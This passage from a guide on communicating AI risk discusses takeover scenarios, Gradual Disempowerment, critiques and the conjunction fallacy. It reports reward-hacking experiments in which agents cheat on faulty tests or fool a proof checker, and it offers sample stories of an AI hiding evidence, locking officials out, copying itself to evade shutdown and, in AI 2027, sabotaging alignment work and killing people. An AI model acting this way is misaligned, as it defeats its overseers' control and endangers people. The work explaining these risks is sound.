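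Even well-informed readers misunderstood the post. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman told Christiano that his wording led people to think no robot armies would seize control, although AI systems in the scenario end up commanding all the military force that matters. Shulman cited a Vox article that described the first part as a story of "human irrelevance" and took "influence" to mean skill at persuading people. Christiano agreed that the article was wrong about influence and that there had been a miscommunication about how the story ends. He still did not want to emphasise robot armies, because people who picture them tend to think the task is to stop AI from killing anyone and to underestimate how hard the rest of the problem is.

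The word "slow" can also mislead. Christiano conceded that the period he described in the first part might look brief to an outsider, perhaps only a year or so before an open takeover. He also thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and the post includes the warning that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". Another commenter, Wei Dai, worried that readers would remember one vivid story and think it was the main or only risk.

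Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could slowly lose control without any AI scheming against them. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. People in rich countries can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because customers earn money from their own work.

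If AI does nearly all work more cheaply than people, people lose both economic and political influence. Workers lose their wages and their power to strike. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. People might ask the state to share out the wealth, but they would then depend on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

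In the milder version of this outcome, people stay comfortable but have almost no say in the economy. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until people cannot afford basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

This makes *Gradual Disempowerment* a good illustration of how humanity could permanently lose its power, but a poor one of misalignment in a single AI system. A different story would better explain why a machine might resist shutdown. Listeners may also hear *Gradual Disempowerment* as a familiar warning about unemployment and conclude that a generous welfare state would solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues think this would shift the problem from the economy to the state.

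Slow scenarios also have weak points. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI progress will continue without interruption. That assumption matters more in a slow scenario than in a sudden one, because laws, recessions and wars have more time to interrupt a process that takes decades. Shulman instead doubted that a gentle decline would last long. He expected people with fairly well-behaved AI to use it to repair the damage, and thought that if they had already lost the power to do so, they would soon lose nearly all control.

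### A real case of cheating

Sceptics can object that nothing like any of these stories has happened. A speaker can partly answer with documented cases of reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each included a test expecting a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. Vaid told the agents not to bypass the tests or write code aimed at particular test cases, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

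Vaid also put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled each piece of code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, most of them running gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. The main results for that model were:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
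| An empty team record, with a note that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The note about acceptance mattered a great deal. With an empty record, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when the instructions included the note, compared with 4 of 68 team agents when the instructions omitted it.

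In another experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheat in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Over the next three rounds, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% where honest agents stayed silent. Warnings from honest agents kept it to 12%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

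Other models behaved differently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

This illustrates misalignment well because the people setting the task wanted correct code or an honest report, but the automatic check rewarded passing the tests, and many agents did what the check rewarded. It also shows that testing an agent alone may not reveal how it will behave in a group.

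But a sceptic can fairly reply that the agents received mixed messages, since the rules forbade cheating while the record suggested that the team tolerated it. Agents often gave this as their reason, and one wrote that the approach "was deemed acceptable". Vaid thinks that the agents took the label as permission, but also considers that they may simply have learned from the record that the method worked. Neither explanation requires the agents to have a secret goal or to want power.

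In most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary use. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case that partly answers this objection. An agent working on mathematical proofs discovered by itself that it could redefine the symbols in an unproven statement to make the statement trivially true, and the automatic checker would accept the proof. It saved the trick as a breakthrough, other agents found the false proofs in a shared library, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

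A real incident can show that a kind of behaviour is possible, which is enough to refute the claim that AI systems always follow clear instructions. To predict what a much more capable system will do, a speaker also needs a reason to expect the behaviour to persist or get worse as systems improve. Vaid's results do not settle whether it will, because the models differed so much and even a perfect score is limited evidence. Vaid cites another team that found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

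The incidents were also far from catastrophic. None of these agents tried to prevent a shutdown or take control of anything outside its task. A speaker who moves from a faked test result to human extinction should explain the steps in between, which are instrumental convergence and the premise about power.

### Films and novels

Listeners often already have a film about AI in mind. The Royal Society report *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter* (2018) concluded that popular stories focus on machines with human form and on extreme hopes and fears. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal then examined about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes, each with a matching fear. For example, people hope for a life without work but fear becoming useless, and they hope AI will give them power over others but fear it will turn against them.

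Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan also surveyed a representative sample of the British public. In *Scary Robots* (2019), they report that 42% could give a plausible definition of AI and 25% thought it meant robots. They asked about eight common ideas of what AI might bring, and only two, an easier life and a longer one, caused more excitement than concern. The survey suggests that many listeners will picture a robot when a speaker means software, though it doesn't show that films produced these views.

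Isabella Hermann, who studies science fiction and politics, thinks fictional AI is better understood as a metaphor for human life and politics than taken literally. In *Artificial Intelligence in Fiction* (2021), she argues that a drama needs characters, so writers make machines conscious or human-like regardless of what the technology can do. This is a good reason not to use a film as evidence about AI.

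A film can still be a starting point. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, accept that *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* give people familiar reference points for losing control of machines. But they warn that heroes and killer robots make the subject seem to belong with "superhero villains" instead of serious policy. They contrast these films with *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. They think it worked because nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities and many viewers had lived through the Second World War, a kind of precedent that AI takeover lacks.

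Speakers who want to sound sober sometimes say that the risk is nothing like *The Terminator*, which can also mislead. Christiano thinks the second part of his own scenario is more like the film, since the machines end up controlling military force. The important difference is that Skynet is hostile.

### "These are really stories about corporations"

Some critics think that all stories of this kind reveal more about the people who tell them than about AI. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed an example from Elon Musk in which an AI told to pick strawberries covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang argued that technology companies are the ones that really pursue a goal so single-mindedly, ignoring the consequences and trying to destroy every competitor.

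Ted Chiang argued that superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could just as easily imagine a kind genie or a mathematician who only proves theorems. He thought people in Silicon Valley imagined "no-holds-barred capitalism" because that was what they knew. Their fears were probably sincere, in his view, but reflected an inability to see moderation as a virtue. He was more worried about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* reproduces a later interview in which he extended the point about capitalism to "most fears about A.I." and to most fears of technology.

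In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2018) agreed that companies resemble a dangerous superintelligence. Everyone in a company can know what makes life worthwhile while the company pursues only profit, and a superintelligence might likewise understand human values without acting on them. But Alexander thought it strange to treat this resemblance as evidence against AI risk. Stars resemble fusion power plants, he wrote, and nobody concludes that we will never build fusion power plants. He also objected that Chiang had the history wrong, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed the idea before technology billionaires adopted it.

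Several of Alexander's readers replied that he had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about capitalism. If companies are dangerous in the way that people fear AI will be, that hardly shows that AI is safe. One reader added that the two worries are connected, since the companies most likely to build a superintelligence care mainly about money.

The readers are right that where people got an idea does not settle whether it is true. Chiang does make one direct argument about AI, that a superintelligence ought to realise that covering the planet in strawberries is in nobody's interest. This is the objection about pointless goals, and it depends on the dispute between Kant and Hume. Instrumental convergence also makes his imagined mathematician less reassuring than it sounds.

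Chiang's comparison of AI to companies may be more useful as a scenario than as a rebuttal. Most people have dealt with a company that pursued its targets at their expense. The speaker should add that companies need human workers and customers, and that governments can shut them down. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes what might happen if those limits disappeared.

James O'Sullivan's more political criticism, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), is that technology "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. A speaker can take this seriously by separating the argument from the companies that benefit from it and not treating superintelligence as certain.

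### "AI is normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Those technologies changed the world without being independent beings with plans. Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species", which the gorilla problem encourages listeners to do.

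Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products and deciding to use them. Each step takes time, so they expect the largest social and economic effects to take decades. They think superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and controlling AI to become a growing share of human work. On this view, drastic measures against a superintelligence would make things worse, and they recommend making society more resilient instead.

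In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They see little middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress.

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, disputes nearly all of this. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits hold back progress and that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible. It also denies that people can rely on controlling AI systems without aligning them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may have reached the right policies for the wrong reasons.

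The disagreement sharpened in autumn 2026. The day after Coxon's resignation, Newport (2026) wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that enlarging today's language models won't be enough. Newport dismissed as a 1960s trope the idea that AI will design its own successors. In November, Williams (2026) pointed out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a view about where AI is going with a view about how fast and how far it will go, so a critic can accept the direction and still doubt the speed.

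That distinction helps a speaker choose a scenario. Slow progress would undermine a story about a sudden takeover, but most of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* would still hold. The disagreement with that paper is about oversight, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a large part of people's jobs, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive human controllers out. Evidence about how companies oversee AI could favour one side long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

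### Three audiences

The sorcerer's apprentice suits a school class because pupils can follow it without knowing anything about computers, and its magic makes it obvious that nobody is predicting these events. After telling the story, the teacher can ask what the broom would do if it cared only about carrying water, was cleverer than the apprentice, and knew he had gone to fetch the axe. Pupils who answer that it would hide the axe have worked out instrumental convergence for themselves. The teacher can then ask who plays the sorcerer in real life, which leads to the objection that people would notice and intervene. The film version may help younger pupils, but *The Terminator* would direct their attention to robots and revenge.

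A legislator needs an example that holds up under hostile questioning. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes policymakers as inclined to dismiss existential risk as overblown and speculative, so Vaid's experiments are a better opening than an invented story. They concern the kind of system companies now use, and they suggest a practical step, testing agents in groups as well as alone. The speaker should volunteer the limits, including the planted cheats and the model that never cheated, because an opponent will mention them otherwise. The speaker should also say that the experiments do not show a risk of extinction, and explain which further premises lead there. If the legislator works on tax or employment, *Gradual Disempowerment* is more relevant, together with Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting people to stay in control.

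A newspaper reader has little time and cannot ask questions, and an editor may cut the qualifications. The story therefore has to make sense in a few sentences and mention the worst outcome openly, so that readers don't repeat Vox's mistake. Christiano's law enforcement example meets these conditions, and a short version might read:

> Suppose a city puts an AI system in charge of policing and judges it by the number of complaints. Complaints fall, partly because the system makes it harder to complain. When the mayor tries to replace it, the system hides the evidence and locks officials out, because it cannot keep complaints down if it is switched off. If armies and power companies relied on similar systems, people might lose control of them all and not survive. This is one example of how things could go wrong, and experts disagree about whether anything like it will happen.

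Readers already know that officials can improve a statistic without improving anything else, so the first half needs no explanation. But the familiar setting may lead them to blame the police, or to think that a better statistic would fix the problem. The attempt to replace the system is there to prevent that second mistake, so an editor who needs to shorten the scenario should cut other sentences first.

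## Deciding how much detail to give

The newspaper version of the policing story does not name the city or the company that built the AI system, or explain how the system locks officials out. A writer with more space could add these details, and readers would probably find the story easier to picture and believe. But each added detail is one more thing that has to come true, so the longer story is less likely to happen than the shorter one.

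### The conjunction rule

The conjunction rule is that two things together can never be more probable than either of them alone. In symbols:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The chance that A and B both happen can't be higher than the chance that A happens, because A happens whenever both do and can also happen without B. This is true even if one causes the other. An AI system that releases a virus to avoid shutdown is one example of an AI system that resists shutdown, so the first can't be more likely than the second.

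People often judge a claim to be more probable when it includes more detail. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer was the choice of 85% of the students, although it breaks the conjunction rule, which says that two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability partly by resemblance, and Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller.

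The error was hard to remove. When the first statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of participants still rated the combination as more likely. When participants were asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the combination. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better, but 36% still made the error.

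Another set of experiments in the same paper is closer to AI scenarios. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate the chance of various events in the following year. Some judged an outcome by itself, and others judged it together with a possible cause. The percentages below are geometric means, averages that a few very high answers do not distort much.

| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
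|---|---|---|
| Students (245) | A flood somewhere in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Professional forecasters and planners (115) | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Professional forecasters and planners | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

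The forecasters were attending an international congress on forecasting in Istanbul, and many used scenarios in their work. They still judged the story that included an invasion to be more than three times as probable as its ending alone.

Some added causes have more effect than others. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by probability. They ranked the finding that he had killed an employee higher when it said he did so to stop the employee from talking to the police, although he could have had other motives. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to people anyway. AI scenarios contain many such causes. Few listeners have wondered how a computer program could earn money or persuade a stranger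 to run an errand, so a plausible answer can greatly change how probable they think the scenario is.

But a listener who learns of a new way for something to happen can reasonably raise their estimate that it will happen. The error is to judge the particular story more likely than the general outcome. The students who judged the flood by itself may have forgotten about earthquakes and given too low a figure. The two groups' answers are inconsistent, but the experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth.

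### Disputes about the experiments

One objection is that people may misread the question, taking "a bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist when it appears next to "a bank teller and active in the feminist movement". Tversky and Kahneman asked another 119 students to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which should have removed the reason for this reading, but 82% still rated the combination higher. Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the forecasting experiment avoids the problem. The people who judged the break in diplomatic relations by itself had not seen the version with an invasion, so they had no reason to read the break as "suspension but no invasion".

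Another objection is that people were judging something other than probability. When Yudkowsky spoke about the conjunction fallacy at a 2009 conference, a report by The New Atlantis (2009) called the example "ridiculous" because "Plausible does not mean probable". People do often listen to stories this way. If a friend explains exactly how an accident happened, the detail is a sign that the friend knows. But the forecasters in Istanbul gave percentages, and in a further experiment students bet on sequences of dice rolls. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% chose a sequence that could not appear unless a shorter one on the list appeared too. Also, a speaker describing the future has not witnessed it, so detail is not a sign of accuracy as it is in the friend's account.

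The longest dispute is about wording. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, argued that many supposed errors disappear when the question is about numbers of cases. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews their 1996 exchange and has some sympathy for Gigerenzer's approach, but much less for his attempt to overturn the original findings. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves reported that wording had a large effect. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students said it was. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the mistake. The rate fell to 11% when the students also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

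Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting people makes it easier to see that one group sits inside the other. A rival explanation is that "probability" has several everyday meanings, including "believability", while "how many" has fewer. In 2001 Kahneman and one of Gigerenzer's collaborators ran experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Asking "how many" did not reliably remove the error, and the two sides still disagreed about why people made it.

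The size of the effect is also open to doubt. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin repeated the Linda experiment in 2010 and found fewer errors when people could earn a little money by answering correctly. Errors became much rarer when people could discuss the question in groups of two or three. Tversky and Kahneman had warned that they designed their problems to produce mistakes, so their percentages do not show how common such mistakes are in everyday life.

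The dispute over wording has a practical use for speakers. Asking "How likely is it that an AI system would escape and release a virus?" invites people to judge how coherent the story is. It is better to say, "Imagine 100 futures in which an AI system escapes from its operators. In how many does it release a virus?" The audience can then see the futures that the story leaves out.

### What imagining an event does

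Picturing an event can be enough to make people think it more likely. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that each group thought its imagined winner more likely to win than the other group did, even though nobody had learned anything new about the candidates.

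Explaining an event also makes it seem more likely. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues gave students case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain a later event in a patient's life, such as a suicide. The students then thought the event more likely, even when they had known from the start that it was hypothetical. Working out how a scenario would happen may therefore influence an audience even when they know it is invented.

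Imagining something can also affect what people do. W. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) visited homeowners in Arizona before cable television was widely available there. Some heard about the advantages of cable, while others imagined enjoying them. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second. In other experiments, people who imagined being arrested or winning a competition thought it more likely to happen to them.

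A vivid scenario can also lower people's estimates of how likely an event is, although these results suggest it would raise them. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) told students that an invented disease was spreading on their campus. Some students were given symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others were given symptoms that were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Some students only read the description, and others tried to imagine having the disease. Compared with only reading, trying to imagine the disease made it seem more likely when the symptoms were easy to imagine and less likely when they were hard to imagine.

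So being vague can bias people's estimates too. "A superintelligence would find a way" gives people almost nothing to picture, and if they try to imagine the disaster and fail, they may take that as evidence that it couldn't happen. A strange mechanism that few people can picture may have the same effect. Sherman's experiment concerned a disease that would strike the students themselves, so it is only suggestive evidence of how people judge a disaster that might happen to humanity. But it is a reason to include at least one concrete example that people can follow.

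### Unpacking an event into parts

In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general account called support theory. They argued that people judge the probability of descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some degree of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A, compared with an alternative B, is the share of the total support that A receives:

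judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually find more support for a general description when someone breaks it into a list of its parts, because the list includes possibilities they had overlooked.

Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about the causes of death in the United States. One group put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58%. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. The equivalent figures for unnatural causes were 32% and 53%. Craig Fox and Richard Birke (2002) found the same tendency in lawyers predicting the results of legal cases.

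The effect depends on which examples are listed. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that listing unusual examples could make a general category seem less likely, even when the list ended with "or any other". This fits Sherman's result. If a speaker illustrates "AI takes control" with three far-fetched methods, listeners may judge the whole category by those methods and forget the more ordinary ones.

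Long lists of good examples can lead people to overestimate how likely each one is. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that when he asked experts on politics to consider detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, many gave probabilities adding up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters, were especially prone to this because they could see how each story might come true. Audiences willing to take every AI scenario seriously may make the same mistake.

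### Five steps and ten routes

The conjunction rule says only that a longer story can't be more likely. To find out how much less likely it is, one has to multiply. Suppose that a story has five steps, and that each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that they all happen is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33, or 33%

If a scenario has five steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about a 33% chance of happening. A listener could find every step convincing and still have good reason to think it probably won't happen. Adding a sixth step at 80% would reduce the chance to 26%.

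The 80% has to be the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. If it is the chance of each step by itself, the combined probability could be anything from zero to 80%, depending on how the steps are related. In AI scenarios, the steps often occur together. For example, a system capable enough to escape its operators is probably also better at resisting recapture, so multiplying separate estimates would give too low a figure.

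Sceptics can misuse this calculation, because almost anything looks improbable when divided into enough steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. At 50% for each stage, Trump's overall chance was about 2%, but he won. His win does not prove that the estimate was wrong, but a candidate who had survived the first few stages would clearly have had better odds in the next.

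The 33% is also the probability of one story, and the same disaster might come about in other ways. Suppose that there are ten routes to a catastrophe, that each has a 3% chance, and that the routes are independent, meaning that whether one happens makes no difference to the chance of any other. Each route has a 97% chance of not happening, so the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 0.26, or 26%

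A critic could go through all ten stories, correctly call each one very unlikely, and still be wrong to dismiss the catastrophe.

This calculation depends heavily on independence. If the ten routes could only happen together, the total would be 3%, the same as for a single route. If no two of them could happen together, it would be 30%. For AI, the most important complication is that the routes probably depend on a shared premise. Suppose that all ten require someone to build a misaligned superintelligence, which has a 10% chance, and that each route then has an independent 30% chance. Each route still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now:

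0.10 × (1 − 0.70¹⁰) = 0.097, or 9.7%

If every route to catastrophe requires a misaligned superintelligence, and the chance of one existing is 10%, the total risk can't exceed 10%, however many routes the speaker adds. Someone who thinks a misaligned superintelligence is nearly impossible shouldn't be persuaded by a long list of methods, because they all depend on it. The list is a good answer to people who accept that premise but expect to block whatever the machine tries. The slow loss of control that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes adds more to the total because it doesn't require a misaligned superintelligence.

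### Early warnings

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, applied the conjunction fallacy to forecasts of catastrophe. People tend to overestimate the chance that seven events at 90% will all happen, which is 48% if they are independent, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of seven independent events at 10% will happen, which is 52%. Human extinction is the second kind of event, since it could come about in many ways, including some nobody has foreseen. But he wrote that a list of possibilities joined by "or" makes for "an awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy".

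Yudkowsky also worried that people might pay more to prevent one vivid attack by a named country than for a defence that would work against any attacker. As a parallel, he described an experiment in which business students planning a trip to Thailand said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average they offered $17.19 for cover on the flight home but only $7.44 for cover on the whole trip, which included that flight.

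He applied the warning to reassurance as well. Someone might say that a technology is safe because a United Nations commission will develop it first, stop it from spreading and build a shield against accidents. This reassurance also depends on many steps, and it fails if any one of them does. The same test should apply to a critic's detailed explanation of how people will keep AI under control.

In the same year, specialists in energy and climate policy gave a similar warning about their own field. When governments and companies need projections of energy demand and carbon dioxide emissions many decades ahead, analysts often give them a few detailed storylines without saying how probable each one is. The storylines are meant to widen people's view of what could happen, but the specialists argued that they were more likely to narrow it. Adding detail makes a storyline seem more probable and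 makes it harder to think of other ways the same outcome could come about. A speaker on AI who tells one excellent story may similarly leave listeners less able to imagine a different one.

### *The Day After Tomorrow*

Detail can also make people stop believing a scenario. In the disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down an ocean current in the Atlantic, a giant wave hits Manhattan and a new ice age begins almost at once. Researchers in three countries studied whether the film changed people's views of climate change.

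Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, questioned people at a cinema in Norwich, England, immediately before and after they saw the film *The Day After Tomorrow*. Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004), in *Double Impact*, did the same in six German cities. Anthony Leiserowitz, in *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), used national surveys in the United States to compare people who had seen the film with people who had not. The American figures below come from his later account, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*.

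| Study | Comparison | Concern or willingness to act | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowe and colleagues | 301 viewers, before and after | Concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 out of 5 | Expectation of experiencing climate change in their lifetime fell from 5.55 to 5.32 out of 8 |
| Reusswig and colleagues | 1,118 viewers, before and after | Willingness to act rose | Share calling global climate change "very probable" fell from 41.8% to 25.7% |
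| Leiserowitz | Viewers and non-viewers | 83% of viewers were concerned, against 72% of non-viewers | More than 80% of viewers expected more intense weather, against 72% of non-viewers |

In the British study, viewers' concern rose slightly after the film, while their belief fell slightly. About 61% gave the same answer about their concern both times, 26% became more concerned and 12% became less concerned. The study's abstract reports a fall in belief in "the likelihood of extreme events", but the question viewers answered both times was about experiencing climate change in their own lifetime. They rated the likelihood of the sudden change in the film only afterwards, so there was no earlier answer to compare it with.

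The German viewers also became less certain, but few became sceptics. The share who called climate change "rather probable" rose from 49.2% to 62.9%, while the share who thought it improbable rose only from about 9% to 11%. Reusswig and colleagues had expected the film to make climate change seem more probable. Their explanation, which they call highly speculative, is that viewers had expected climate change to mean slow warming, and may have thought it less likely once the film showed it as a sudden ice age.

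Comments from the British viewers support this explanation. A month after the survey, Lowe and colleagues held discussions with eleven of them. One asked, "how can you freeze the world in a day?" Another complained that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started" and thought the film would have had more impact if viewers had known.

In the American study, by contrast, viewers were more concerned and more convinced, even after Leiserowitz allowed for political views and other characteristics. They were also more likely to think that global warming could cause a new ice age, an idea that Reusswig and colleagues rated as very improbable or false. The film may therefore have made its least realistic detail more believable to some viewers.

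The studies do not necessarily contradict one another. The German audience had little room to become more convinced, because about 91% already thought climate change probable. The British and German researchers questioned people as they left the cinema and had no comparison group, so some of the change might have come from answering the same questions twice. Leiserowitz had a comparison group, but people chose whether to see the film, and viewers may have differed from non-viewers in ways the surveys did not record.

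Together, the studies show that how worried people are is a poor guide to what they believe, though not that vivid stories generally make people more worried and less convinced. A speaker can't assume that an audience that looks shaken by an AI scenario finds it credible, and some listeners may decide that the whole risk is as far-fetched as the story's weakest scene.

### Which details to keep

A useful test is to change a detail and see whether the argument changes. If it does, the detail should stay. Consider this scenario:

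> In March 2031, an AI system at a company in Seattle learns that engineers will replace it on Friday. It copies itself to a data centre in Iceland, makes $40 million by trading currencies and pays a chemist in Prague to release a modified flu virus at three airports.

The date, the cities, the sum of money and the airports could all be different without affecting the argument. They give a critic something to attack and make the story less probable. The scenario also leaves out the one thing that listeners most need to know, which is why the system would object to being replaced. A better version might read:

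> An AI system that runs a company's investments learns that engineers plan to replace it. It has come to pursue profit for its own sake, and it expects to make less profit if they succeed. So it copies itself to computers that the company does not control and pays for them with money it earns online. When the engineers switch off the original, the copies keep running.

This version keeps the goal, the reason to resist and the means of escape. It also keeps the online earnings, because listeners would otherwise wonder how a program could pay for computers. A detail that answers such a doubt can be worth including even though it makes the story less probable. Details from real cases are especially useful if they are accurate. Exotic technology is usually better described in general terms, because a mechanism that sounds absurd, such as the much-mocked "diamondoid bacteria", can become the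 only thing people remember.

A single connected story is the right choice when the audience needs to understand why one step leads to the next. Once they understand that, and begin to ask how a system on stolen computers could threaten humanity, several short routes work better:

> It might make itself so useful that nobody dares switch it off. It might break into the computers that run power stations and armies. It might pay or deceive people into doing what it can't do itself. Or it might fail because someone finds the copies early or other AI systems help stop it.

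These routes differ in kind, so a defence against one would not block the others. Three is usually enough. The calculation with ten routes shows why alternatives matter, but an audience that hears all ten may add up its impressions and overestimate the probability, as Tetlock's experts did. The last sentence describes a way the danger could pass, which should help correct this. Speakers should also name the premise that all the routes share, which is that a capable system has a goal that people did not intend and cannot easily change. A listener who rejects that premise can then object to it directly, without having to argue about details such as power stations.

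A speaker who describes several routes still needs to say what kind of story each one is and how likely they think the outcome is. A speaker with time for only one route can introduce it with "for example" and add that blocking it would leave others open.

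## How a scenario comes to be read as a forecast

When a scenario is long and detailed, readers can easily forget that it was offered as an example. The best-known recent case is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published on 3 April 2025. It has a year in its title and describes events month by month. Its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the central events, but they thought it more likely than not that those events would happen later. Several newspapers still reported it as a confident prediction for 2027.

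### What *AI 2027* describes

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which builds AI systems mainly to speed up AI research. By early 2026 these systems help the company improve its algorithms 50% faster than it would without them. In early 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model, and the race between the two countries tightens.

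Progress then becomes much faster because each generation of AI helps build the next. AI 2027 calls this an intelligence explosion. In March 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that can do the work of its best programmers, in August one that can do all AI research, and in December a superintelligence.

The August system, Agent-4, is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks and tested its honesty only on the narrow range of questions where honesty could be checked. It ends up caring about research and influence, and treats everything else as an annoying constraint. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their work on alignment, and someone leaks their memo to the New York Times. In October a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor two months behind.

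In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it, and the successor wins officials' trust by giving them excellent advice. Robots build factories that build more robots. The American and Chinese AIs arrange a treaty that puts a single new system in charge, supposedly for everyone's benefit but really for their own. In mid-2030 that system finds people an obstacle to its expansion and kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

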